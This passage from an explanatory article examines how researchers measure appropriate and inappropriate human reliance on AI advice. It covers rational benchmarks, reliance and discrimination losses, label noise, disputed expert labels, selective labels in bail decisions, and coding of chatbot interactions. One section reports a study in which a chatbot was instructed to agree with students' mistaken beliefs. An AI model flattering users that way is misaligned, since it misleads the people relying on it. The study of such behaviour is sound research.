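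Suppose also that, in the invented data set, 30 of the 90 disagreements concern visibly blurred scans, and the system is right in only 9 of them. In the other 60, where the scans are sharp, it is right in 51. Blur does not show which diagnosis is correct, but the trainees can see it before they decide.

The *reliance level* is the share of disagreement cases in which the person chose the AI's answer. The trainees did so in 48 of 90 cases, or 53.3%. In a yes-or-no task, the reliance level is the same as the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues leave out confirmation cases because there is nothing to choose between.

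The *rational baseline* is the best result someone can get by always following the same recommender. Always following the trainees' first answers gives 60%, and always following the system gives 75%, so the baseline is 75%.

The *rational benchmark* is the best result from choosing case by case. The ideal decision-maker keeps the trainee's answer on blurred scans and is right in 21 of 30 cases. They follow the system on sharp scans and are right in 51 of 60. The shared answer is right in 90 of the 110 confirmation cases, so the total is 162 right decisions out of 200, or 81%.

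This ideal decision-maker follows the system in 60 of the 90 disagreements, so the best reliance level is 66.7%. The trainees' 53.3% is lower, and therefore they under-relied, despite their high traditional rate of over-reliance. (The system was also right in 66.7% of the disagreements, but that is a coincidence. The best level depends on how often the system is the better bet. If nobody could see the blur, it would be the better bet in all 90 cases, and the best level would be 100%.)

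The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best result for someone who accepts advice as often as the trainees did. This person would use all 48 acceptances on sharp scans and expect 40.8 right answers from them. Keeping the trainee's answer adds 1.8 right answers on the other 12 sharp scans and 21 on the blurred scans. With the 90 from the confirmation cases, the total is 153.6, or 76.8%.

| | Policy | Accuracy |
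|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | Follow the system on all 60 sharp scans | 81% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Follow the system on 48 of the 60 sharp scans | 76.8% |
| Rational baseline | Always follow the system | 75% |
| Behaviour | What the trainees did | 72% |

The trainees fell nine points short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues split this shortfall in two and divide each part by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here six points, which is the most that combining the two recommenders could add:

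reliance loss = (81 − 76.8) / 6 = 0.70

discrimination loss = (76.8 − 72) / 6 = 0.80

*Reliance loss* comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* from accepting it in the wrong cases. The two add up to 1.5, which means the trainees lost 1.5 times the most that the combination could have added, and so ended up below the baseline.

The unit of measurement matters because the same distance from the best reliance level can lower performance a lot or hardly at all. If both recommenders were guessing, every reliance level would be equally good. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports an experiment with decision aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. People tended to underuse the aid. This was close to the ideal strategy with the least reliable aid, which deserved little weight, but very inefficient with the more reliable ones.

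Persuading people to accept more advice may raise their accuracy by much less than the reliance loss. Suppose the hospital gets the trainees to accept 12 more pieces of advice, which brings them to the best reliance level. They had rejected advice 42 times, and the system was right in 24 of those cases. If the 12 are a random selection from those 42, the trainees gain about seven right answers and lose about five. Their accuracy rises from 72% to 72.9%, a gain of 0.9 points, compared with a reliance loss of 4.2 points. To gain the full 4.2 points, they would also need perfect discrimination. Guo and colleagues accept that, in practice, measures to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

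Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the advice, as when a system highlights a path through a maze that a person can trace. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disagrees, arguing that information can also be useful through its correlation with other things the person sees. The blur supports this second view, because it raises the best attainable accuracy from 75% to 81% without verifying the advice.

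### Three experiments reanalysed

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with different amounts of help from an AI system. People did better and accepted more advice when they had more help. They did best when they saw both the system's answer and a statement of the system's accuracy.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the five conditions in which people saw the system's answer, and in all five the system alone did better than the people using it. It also did better than the mis-reliant benchmark, which means that people rejected so much advice that they would have done worse than the system even if they had chosen perfectly which advice to reject. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because the system was so much better than the people. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary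 performance.

A small gap also makes the scaled losses hard to interpret. If the trainees' benchmark had been 76% instead of 81%, their total loss would have been 4 instead of 1.5, even if they had done exactly the same thing. It is safer to report the losses in percentage points as well.

The reanalysis also compared people who saw a heatmap of important words with people who saw a statement of the system's accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people recognise where the system outperformed them. This is a little surprising, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review. Perhaps it led people to keep their own answers only when they felt very sure.

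*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used an AI system about as accurate as the participants, so that neither had a large advantage. People judged the sentiment of texts or answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some participants saw only the system's answer. Others also saw explanations for its top answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two depending on its confidence.

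Teams of people and the system did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the teams' performance. Explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data and found that people accepted advice more often than was best. This lowered their performance only slightly, because the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination, meaning that people accepted advice on the wrong questions. The teams also gained only a small part of what combining human and AI judgement could have given them. A researcher who saw only the over-reliance might try to lower people's general trust in the system, which would have recovered very little of the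 loss. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the system is likely to fail.

A reanalysis of the same experiment, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), casts doubt on the complementary performance. It covered all three tasks, with 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. The teams realised between 21% and 38% of the gain available to somebody who always picked the right recommender. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann then treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, to test whether the results would hold for new questions. The teams' advantage held for the two sentiment tasks but not for the LSAT, so complementary performance can depend on which questions the researchers chose.

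In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants read a defendant's profile, estimated the probability of re-arrest and made a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, while others answered first, then saw it and could revise their answers. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Guo and colleagues found that the baselines and benchmarks differed between the groups, so equal accuracy did not mean equally good use of advice. People who answered first did better relative to what was attainable. They had less reliance loss and slightly more discrimination loss, which suggests that answering first brought their reliance closer to the best level without helping them tell when the AI was right. This needs checking, because in an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different method, Guo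 and colleagues write that the other group had the lower reliance loss, although they also say that all their conclusions hold.

They also conclude that people did better at estimating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Participants' scores were 1 minus the squared error, so a wrong yes-or-no prediction scored 0, while answering "50%" always scored 0.75. A more convincing result is that advice improved people's performance in the probability task but hardly at all in the yes-or-no task.

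### A benchmark can be too high or too low

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often each recommender is right in each kind of case. With two kinds of scan and 90 disagreements, they can count. But if they treat every scan as its own kind, each kind contains only one case, so the "ideal" decision-maker knows who was right in it and always picks that recommender. This brings back the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove, and raises the benchmark from 81% to 90%. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

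Overfitting also changes the balance between the losses. With the benchmark at 90%, the mis-reliant benchmark is 84%, because the ideal decision-maker would make 48 right switches and miss 12. Poor discrimination then accounts for 12 of the 18 points lost, or 67%, compared with 53% before. The choice of method can therefore make poor discrimination seem to cause a larger share of the loss than it does.

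This matters for the finding about Bansal and colleagues' experiment because Guo and colleagues used the overfitted version in their main analysis. They treat it as an upper limit and also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking on held-out data that the groups are not too fine. Discrimination was still the main source of loss in the LSAT data when they used the grouping method, which makes the finding a good deal more credible.

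The opposite error is to leave out information that people could see. Suppose the researchers never recorded which scans were blurred. They would set the benchmark at 75%, the same as the baseline, so the gap would be zero and the scaled losses would be undefined. The best result they could calculate for somebody with the trainees' reliance level would be 68%. The trainees got 72%, more than the supposed maximum, because they used information that the researchers had not recorded. In less extreme cases, the researchers underestimate the loss without getting an impossible result that would reveal the error.

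### Payoffs and effort

The best level of reliance also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If we only count right answers, we treat a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, but hospitals would not weigh them equally.

Suppose a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. On a sharp scan, the trainee sees a tumour and the system, which is right in 85% of such disagreements, reports none. Following the system has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, while keeping the trainee's answer has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The trainee should therefore reject the advice even though it is probably right. Following it would be better only if the system were right in more than about 91% of such cases.

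Suppose the trainee sees no tumour on a blurred scan but the system reports one. The system is right in only 30% of such disagreements, but following it has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 3 for ignoring it. If the 85% and 30% figures apply whether or not the system reports a tumour, the best policy is to report a tumour whenever either the trainee or the system does. The best reliance level is then the share of disagreements in which the system reported the tumour, which may be far from 66.7%.

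Researchers can set the payoffs in an experiment. Outside the laboratory, often nobody has written them down, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible payoff ratios and see whether the conclusion changes. If the trainees count as under-relying at a ratio of one and over-relying at a ratio of ten, the data alone aren't enough to tell which they did.

Participants may also lack the information needed to reach the benchmark. Hullman, one of the framework's developers, argues with Kale and Hartline in *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) that researchers can blame a loss on bias only if the experiment gave participants what they needed to decide well. Otherwise, the benchmark still measures how much better the decisions could have been, but the remedy may simply be to give participants more information.

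The benchmark does not account for the effort of checking the AI's advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes, citing earlier experiments, that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. If a system is right 99% of the time, a person has to check about 100 answers to find one mistake. At two minutes per check, that takes more than three hours, assuming the person recognises the mistake. That much checking may be well worth it for a cancer diagnosis but would be absurd for a film recommendation.

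*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes effort in the score, which is a weighted sum of false positives, false negatives and cases where people have to reconcile the advice with their own contradictory view. For the trainees, advice reduced errors from 80 to 56 but contradicted their own view 90 times. If all errors have equal weight, the advice was worth having only if resolving a contradiction had less than 24/90, or about 27%, of the weight of a wrong diagnosis.

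Researchers could also subtract the effort of judging advice from the benchmark, but they would need to know how much effort people's choices took. Otherwise, some of the discrimination loss they measure may come from people reasonably deciding not to spend ten minutes on an LSAT question for a few cents. Researchers can test this by raising the payment. If discrimination improves, people could already tell good advice from bad but hadn't thought it worth the effort.

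### Knowing what people would have answered

The framework requires a human recommendation for every case. In a two-step study, this is the participant's initial judgement, although asking for it changes how people respond to the advice. Bansal and colleagues assigned people to work either with or without the AI, so for their data the human recommendation has to come from other people who answered the same question.

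This stand-in can distort the measured reliance level. If a participant would have chosen B anyway, the AI recommends B, and the stand-in chose C, the participant appears to have deferred to the AI in a disagreement that never existed. Such cases raise the measured reliance level, so the finding that people relied on the system slightly too much is less certain than it would be in a two-step study. Guo and colleagues define the human adviser and the decision-maker as separate roles that the same person can fill. In some workplaces different people fill them, for example when a senior physician receives both a junior colleague's opinion and the system's. The human recommendation is then recorded, so researchers don't need a stand-in.

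Another restriction is that the ideal decision-maker can only pick one of the two recommendations. This doesn't matter in a yes-or-no task, but people can average numerical estimates, and the average may be closer to the truth than either one. The benchmark is then no longer an upper limit on what people could achieve. Guo and colleagues leave numerical estimates to future work.

### Weighing evidence instead of picking an answer

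Later work accounts for people who combine the AI's evidence with their own instead of choosing between them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information on its own from the value it adds to what the person already knows. A better score on a standard test shows that the AI's information has become more valuable on its own, but a person who receives advice benefits only from what it adds to their knowledge.

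*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who weights their own evidence and the AI's, adds the two together, and chooses the answer that the total favours. The best weights depend on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. People who ignore the overlap count the shared evidence twice, a mistake called *correlation neglect*.

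Their formulas show that too little trust can partly cancel the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Take a person who is right 76% of the time alone, and a system that uses half of that person's evidence and nothing else, and is right 69% of the time. The person should ignore the system. If they treat its advice as independent evidence and give it full weight, their accuracy falls to 75%. If they distrust it and give it a quarter of that weight, their accuracy is almost 76%, so correcting the distrust but not the double counting would make them less accurate.

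Kong and colleagues split the loss into a part due to correlation neglect and a part due to undertrust, which they relate to Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss and reliance loss. They applied this to ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Correcting this would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama, although people behaved almost the same way with both. The estimate of trust is fairly precise, but the estimate of how well people allowed for overlap is imprecise because the data contained little overlap.

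*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information decisions contain, compared with the most that anyone could extract from all the recorded data. In one experiment, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of this maximum, people's own decisions about 15%, and people's decisions with AI advice only about 30%. The method also identifies which cues each party used. The AI relied more on flickering faces, while people relied more on whether someone in the scene had dark skin. Such results are more specific than a reliance level, so designers can use them to point out the cues people are missing.

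Even with detailed data, researchers can disagree about whether a team beat its best member. Kong and colleagues place GPT-4o among the systems that do better alone than with a person. Riedl and Weidmann, who also used ChatBench, report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, whose score they put at 71%.

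## When the right answer is uncertain, late or disputed

All the scores so far depend on knowing whether the advice was right. This is certain by assumption in the invented data set, and in the hotel-review experiment because paid workers had written the fake reviews. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly applied reliance measures to classification tasks with a fixed ground truth. In other tasks, the "right answer" may be an annotator's mistake, an opinion other experts reject, or an outcome nobody has seen yet.

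### Wrong labels

Suppose 5% of the labels for the 200 scans are wrong. In a yes-or-no task, a wrong label makes right advice look wrong or wrong advice look right. On average, researchers will then mark 55 pieces of advice as wrong, including 47.5 of the 50 that really are wrong and 7.5 of the 150 that are right. The trainees followed 60% of the wrong advice and 82.7% of the right advice, so they followed an average of 34.7 of these 55. Measured over-reliance, as traditionally defined, rises from 60% to 63.1%.

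The distortion grows as the system improves. A system that is right 95% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 200 cases. Researchers would mark 9.5 of those mistakes as wrong, along with 9.5 pieces of right advice, so half of the advice they marked wrong would be right. If the trainees accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, measured over-reliance would be 71.3%.

| AI accuracy | Advice marked wrong that is really right | True over-reliance | Measured over-reliance |
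|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14% | 60% | 63.1% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 71.3% |
| 99% | 84% | 60% | 79.0% |

The calculation assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the system advised or the trainee decided. It also assumes that people would treat a better system's advice the same way, although in practice they would probably accept more of it. The rate goes up because some right advice is counted as wrong, and people follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

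Label quality therefore matters more as AI improves, because the system makes fewer real mistakes while label errors stay just as common. If a hospital replaced the 75% system with the 95% one, its measured over-reliance would rise by eight points even if its trainees handled advice exactly as before.

Scores that use only disagreement cases are distorted too. With 5% random errors, the trainees' RAIR falls from 60% to 59.5% and their RSR from 60% to 58.1%, so they seem slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Under-reliance barely changes (from 17.3% to 17.7%) because right advice is much more common than wrong advice.

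Label errors can be systematic. If developers train a system on labels from the same source that researchers later use as ground truth, the system may learn the annotators' mistakes. Researchers will then count accepting such a mistake as appropriate reliance and rejecting it as under-reliance. These errors can hide over-reliance, whereas the random errors in the example exaggerated it.

*NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates the accuracy of AI news reporting, illustrates how unreliable even expert labels can be. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. For instance, experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A reliance study that used the experts' labels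 would have counted anyone who accepted the AI's verdict on that claim as over-relying.

The 60% covers only claims on which the AI judge and the experts disagreed, because the fact-checkers reviewed no others, so it is not the error rate of the expert labels as a whole. Reviewing only disagreements also introduces a bias, because it can correct labels that unfairly counted against the AI but not labels on which the experts and the AI made the same mistake.

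### Experts who disagree

Labels are sometimes doubtful because the case itself is ambiguous. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two sets of expert labels and got different results. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once with a classifier's advice and once without, 28 days apart. In the session with advice, the students answered first and could then revise.

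The first labels came from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. The classifier matched these labels on 35 of the 50 images. But Baltay and his co-authors noticed that the labels often conflicted with both the students' answers and the classifier's, so they asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images again. The three did not see the original labels, the advice or the students' answers. They graded 23 of the 50 knees as doubtful, between healthy and diseased, and judged that five knees the repository had labelled healthy were diseased.

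Over-reliance made up 15.6% of all decisions by the repository's labels and 7.8% by the panel's labels on the 27 images that were not doubtful. The traditional rate, which is over-reliance as a share of the decisions with wrong advice, fell from about 52% to 35%.

The apparent benefit of the advice was also smaller by the panel's labels. Accuracy was 60.4% without advice and 65.3% with it by the repository's labels, a clearly significant gain. The corresponding figures by the panel's labels were 78.4% and 80.8%, and the gain was not significant in the main analysis, although it was in a secondary test (p = 0.037). Extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the repository's labels but not by the panel's, where the association was in the opposite direction.

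The evidence does not show that the panel corrected the repository. Before discussing the cases, the three panel members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may simply have applied a stricter standard. Baltay and colleagues claim only that conclusions about the students' behaviour depended on which experts supplied the labels.

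They also did not find that the classifier had inherited the repository's mistakes. The classifier matched the repository on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository, compared with 82% of the rest.

Experts can also agree on the facts but differ on how strictly to apply a standard. *NewsBench* attributes most of its experts' disagreement to differences in strictness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which had experts rate AI responses about mental health, one expert gave the same low score to 92% of responses on professional boundaries, while another spread the scores over the three higher grades. The study attributes this to different opinions about what an AI must disclaim. If so, neither expert made an error, and whether a user who followed one of those responses relied on it appropriately depends on which expert's standard is used.

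### Proxies

Researchers often cannot observe what they care about, so they measure something related instead. Guo and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined experiment in which people predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. Courts usually care more about whether the defendant will commit another crime. Some people reoffend without being caught, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing.

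Even accurate arrest records can be a poor measure of reoffending. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending, but the police catch 80% of reoffenders in the first defendant's neighbourhood and 40% in the second's. Their chances of re-arrest are then 32% and 16%, so a system that predicts re-arrest accurately will rate the first defendant as twice the risk. A judge who knows about the difference in policing may sensibly treat the two alike, but in a study that uses re-arrest as ground truth, the judge will seem to ignore good advice.

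These errors are all in the same direction, so a larger study would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If no better measure exists, researchers can at least describe their result as reliance on predictions of re-arrest and avoid drawing conclusions about crime.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Some outcomes take time to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when people ask an AI system for advice or help with a plan, researchers may need to measure results days or weeks later. Loan outcomes can take years. If a study ends after 12 months and a borrower defaults in the 13th, the advice to lend still counts as right. Ending a study early therefore makes loan officers who follow advice to lend look better than they are.

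Acting on advice can also change the outcome. Suppose a system warns that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, and the physician starts treatment in response. The patient stays well. The record shows a warning with no infection after it, so the physician may appear to have over-relied on a false alarm.

In other cases, the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant, researchers cannot find out whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime.

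Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether arrested people must deposit cash bail or can be released on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment rates the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where it was hidden and 24% of those where it was shown.

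The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and imposed cash bail in 243 of them, following the recommendation 173 times and going against it 70 times. Nobody knows how these 243 people would have behaved on a signature bond, so researchers cannot tell whether the recommendation was right. An over-reliance rate based only on known outcomes could count cases where a judge wrongly followed advice to release someone, but it would leave out every case where a judge wrongly followed advice to impose cash bail.

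The random assignment still makes a comparison possible. Suppose there are two groups of 100 similar defendants, and an unknown number N in each would behave well if released. Without advice, a judge releases 70, of whom 60 behave well and 10 do not. The judge has made 10 mistakes by releasing people and N − 60 by imposing bail on people who would have behaved well, a total of N − 50. With advice, the judge releases 72, of whom 63 behave well and 9 do not, so the total is 9 + (N − 63), or N − 54. The advice has therefore prevented four mistakes, whatever N is.

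In the real trial, showing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The system decided no cases alone, so Ben-Michael and his co-authors could only calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. From these limits, they found that the system alone would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime. It would also have required cash bail more often from people who did not need it.

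Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants their risk scores and this changed their behavior, N would no longer be the same in both groups. The method can show whether advice helped overall, but it cannot show whether the judge was right to follow the recommendation in any particular case, and it does not recover the 243 missing labels.

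Researchers without a randomised trial may try to estimate the missing outcomes of detained people from those of similar people whom the judge released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that judges may see information that is not in the records. If a judge detained one of two people with identical records because of something said in court, the released person's behaviour is poor evidence of what the detained person would have done. For cases where researchers cannot rule this out, the paper calculates a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

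A different approach uses the experts' own decisions. On a child-maltreatment hotline, staff see later outcomes only for the reports they decide to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) supplements these outcomes with decisions on which experts consistently agree. This did well in simulations, apart from a known failure mode. It is particularly risky for measuring reliance, because staff who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong answer, and researchers would then mark the AI's correct advice as wrong.

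### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even with perfect labels, chance affects reliance scores. Suppose a faulty system reports a tumour on half of all scans at random. A trainee who knows about the fault looks carefully at a scan, sees no tumour and ignores the system's report of one. A biopsy then finds a tumour too small to see on the scan. The usual definition counts this as under-reliance because the trainee rejected correct advice, even though the system was right only by luck and the trainee had no reason to believe it.

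Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes, partly because that standard could make it "inappropriate" to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happens to go badly.

In the invented data set, even a trainee who followed the best policy, ignoring the system on blurred scans and following it on sharp ones, would have nine cases of under-reliance and nine of over-reliance. Their RAIR would be 85% and their RSR 70%, so a researcher who expects 100% on both is expecting trainees to be lucky as well as to judge well.

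Over many decisions, good and bad luck tend to even out, which makes it easier to see who judges well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a 2025 study that found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having such an address does little to predict how people behave before trial. A pattern like that is stronger evidence of poor judgement than a single bad outcome.

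### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy for doubtful labels is to ask several experts. If three experts are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority label is wrong in 0.7% of cases. For the 95% accurate system, using the majority label would lower measured over-reliance from 71.3% to 62.8%, close to the true 60%. But experts tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the real improvement will be smaller.

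Experts can also discuss a case until they agree, which is called *adjudication*. This works well when somebody has overlooked a detail, but when the experts hold different standards, discussion may produce agreement without making the label more correct. The mental health experts still disagreed after a 90-minute session meant to align their ratings, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* warns that more discussion could merely make them conform. In the knee study, the panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of individual grades.

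*Probabilistic labels* record how much experts disagree. If three out of four experts see a tumour and the system reports none, the advice counts as three-quarters wrong and one-quarter right, so somebody who follows it adds 0.75 to the count of over-reliance. This is fairer than treating a split vote as a certainty, but the share of experts who favour an answer is not necessarily the probability that it is true. The method can also understate people's skill, because it gives them no credit for recognising the truth when the experts were divided.

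*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) measures how far experts agree on each answer and accounts for this when scoring models and people. It finds that in subjective fields such as medicine, models and human experts almost never score well unless the experts who supplied the labels largely agreed. When those experts disagreed, another, independent expert also performed worse. A physician's poor reliance score on disputed cases may therefore reveal little about the physician. Reporting scores separately for agreed and disputed cases would make the effect of disagreement visible.

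Leaving out disputed cases is simpler, but it changes what the study measures. In the knee study, dropping the 23 doubtful images while keeping the repository's labels lowered over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4% of decisions. Changing the labels of the remaining images lowered it further, to 7.8%. So more than half of the fall came from removing hard cases, where people most need advice. Of the 27 images left, 21 showed diseased knees and six showed healthy ones, so a student who called every knee diseased would have been right 78% of the time.

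*Sensitivity analysis* means repeating the calculation under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. Baltay and his co-authors scored the doubtful knees first as healthy and then as diseased. The table gives over-reliance under each scoring rule, calculated partly from the counts they report.

| Labels | Doubtful images | Over-reliance, of all decisions | Over-reliance, of decisions with wrong advice |
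|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Kept | 15.6% | 52% |
| Repository | Left out | 11.4% | 44% |
| Panel | Left out | 7.8% | 35% |
| Panel | Counted as healthy | 13.9% | 46% |
| Panel | Counted as diseased | 20.9% | 52% |

Judged by the panel's labels, the main analysis found no significant benefit from the advice, whether the doubtful images were left out, counted as diseased or counted as healthy. But the type of over-reliance it found depended on that choice. With the doubtful images left out or counted as diseased, every case of over-reliance was a student accepting advice that a diseased knee was healthy. With them counted as healthy, most cases (247 of 354) were students accepting advice that a healthy knee was diseased. A designer who saw only one of these analyses might try to fix the wrong kind of mistake.

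Researchers can vary the assumed harm of each mistake in the same way. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations under a range of such assumptions. The judge did better unless a missed court date or new crime was assumed to be much more harmful than an unnecessarily harsh decision. Readers can apply their own view of these harms, but they can't use the result to decide which view to take.

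To correct for luck, researchers can judge a decision by the evidence available when the person made it, as the rational benchmark does. People are then not penalised for ignoring a lucky guess. But researchers still need labels to work out how often the system is right in each kind of case. When there are two possible answers and 5% of labels are wrong at random, a system that is right 95% of the time appears to be right only 90.5% of the time. Random errors pull every adviser's measured accuracy towards 50%, but the better adviser still looks better. Systematic errors can reverse that ranking, in which case the benchmark's "ideal" decision-maker follows the wrong adviser.

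### When people have to label the behaviour too

In a yes-or-no task, a computer can record whether someone followed the advice. But when people work with a chatbot for half an hour, researchers usually have to read the record and classify each action themselves, which adds another source of error.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 students who fixed faulty machine-learning programs with help from two chatbots, one of which the researchers had instructed to go along with the students' mistaken beliefs. Two coders labelled each question, reply and change to the program, and grouped these into stretches of work, each with a single goal. They classified each stretch as over-reliance, under-reliance, appropriate reliance on the chatbot or appropriate reliance on oneself. A fifth category, "conceptual", covered students who asked for an explanation and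 changed nothing.

Students relied on both chatbots about equally often, but spent significantly more of their time over-relying on the agreeable one. To check the labels, both coders independently coded six of the 48 sessions. Their overall kappa was 0.71, above the researchers' minimum of 0.60. They agreed most on what kind of change a student had made to the program (0.82) and least on its outcome, such as whether it was correct (0.58). The lower figure matters more here because the outcome of a change helps to separate over-reliance from appropriate reliance.

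The findings also call for caution because the lead coder had run the sessions and already had impressions of how each chatbot affected the students. In addition, the definition of over-reliance included a reply that confirmed the student's mistaken idea, and the agreeable chatbot was designed to give more such replies. Taken literally, the definition leaves out a student who asks a sensible question, gets a wrong answer and uses it. Most researchers would call this over-reliance, but it fits none of the five categories.

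*Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows why correctness was hard to code. The researchers watched eight students use ChatGPT on a similar task and coded reliance after each reply. A student could apply part of a sound solution and end up with a program that worked much worse. Another spent a long time trying settings ChatGPT had suggested that were reasonable in principle but unsuitable for the data. Such advice was good if judged by its method but not if judged by its results, so coders need to choose one of these standards before they start.

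Coders can disagree often and still get a respectable agreement score. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders used a five-level scale to rate how much 20 people had delegated to an AI system. They chose the same level for only half of the people, but were never more than one level apart. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. That is adequate for showing a broad trend, but it would be much less adequate if researchers counted everyone above level three as over-reliant, because a one-level difference could then change the label.

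Rare actions cause the opposite problem. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which coded conversations with an AI agent, reached a kappa of at least 0.65 on ten of its twelve codes, and the two exceptions were the rarest. Suppose two coders each find three cases of over-reliance in 100 actions, with only one in common. They agree on 96 of the 100 actions, yet kappa is only 0.31, because they would have agreed on about 94 by chance. Both figures are correct, but papers should also report the most informative one, which is that both coders flagged only one of the five actions that either of them flagged.

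Some codes are too rare for agreement scores to be much use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) labelled signs of reliance in people's relationships with AI companions. It found 178 instances of emotional dependence, with reasonably good agreement between coders, but only one instance of compulsively returning to the AI.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count actions outside the main categories. Suppose coders classify 100 stretches of work and find 20 cases of over-reliance, 40 of other kinds of reliance and 40 in which the person only asked for explanations. Over-reliance is 20% of all the work, or 33% if the requests for explanations are excluded. A chatbot that prompts more of these requests than another can have a lower rate of over-reliance across all the work, even if its users are no better at spotting its mistakes.

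## Measuring reliance on chatbots and other open-ended tools

To calculate RAIR, RSR or a switch percentage, researchers need an initial judgement, a single piece of advice and a single final decision. A conversation with a chatbot may contain none of these. For example, suppose a physician asks a chatbot what could explain a patient's tiredness and weight loss, and it lists three possible causes. The physician asks which blood tests would tell them apart, decides against one of the tests, asks about a drug interaction, and has the chatbot draft a letter to a specialist, which the physician edits and sends. The physician may have relied on the chatbot too much or too little at any point in this conversation.

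Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why the older measures work poorly for language models. People use these models in back-and-forth conversations, the models produce long texts instead of labels, and people use them for tasks with very different standards of success.

### What changes when advice is a conversation

In a conversation, researchers can record an initial judgement only once, before the first reply. By the fifth turn, a physician's opinion reflects four replies, so it no longer shows what the physician would have thought alone. Researchers could ask for an opinion before every turn, but few people would keep chatting normally if they were questioned that often.

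Replies are also often only partly right. A chatbot may name the right disease but the wrong drug dose. Even when someone is choosing between just two options, it may argue for both, decline to recommend either, or recommend one for reasons only partly sound. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a person who accepts the chatbot's argument but not its recommendation. In the agreement percentage, this is counted as rejection, although the argument may have changed how the person thinks about the choice.

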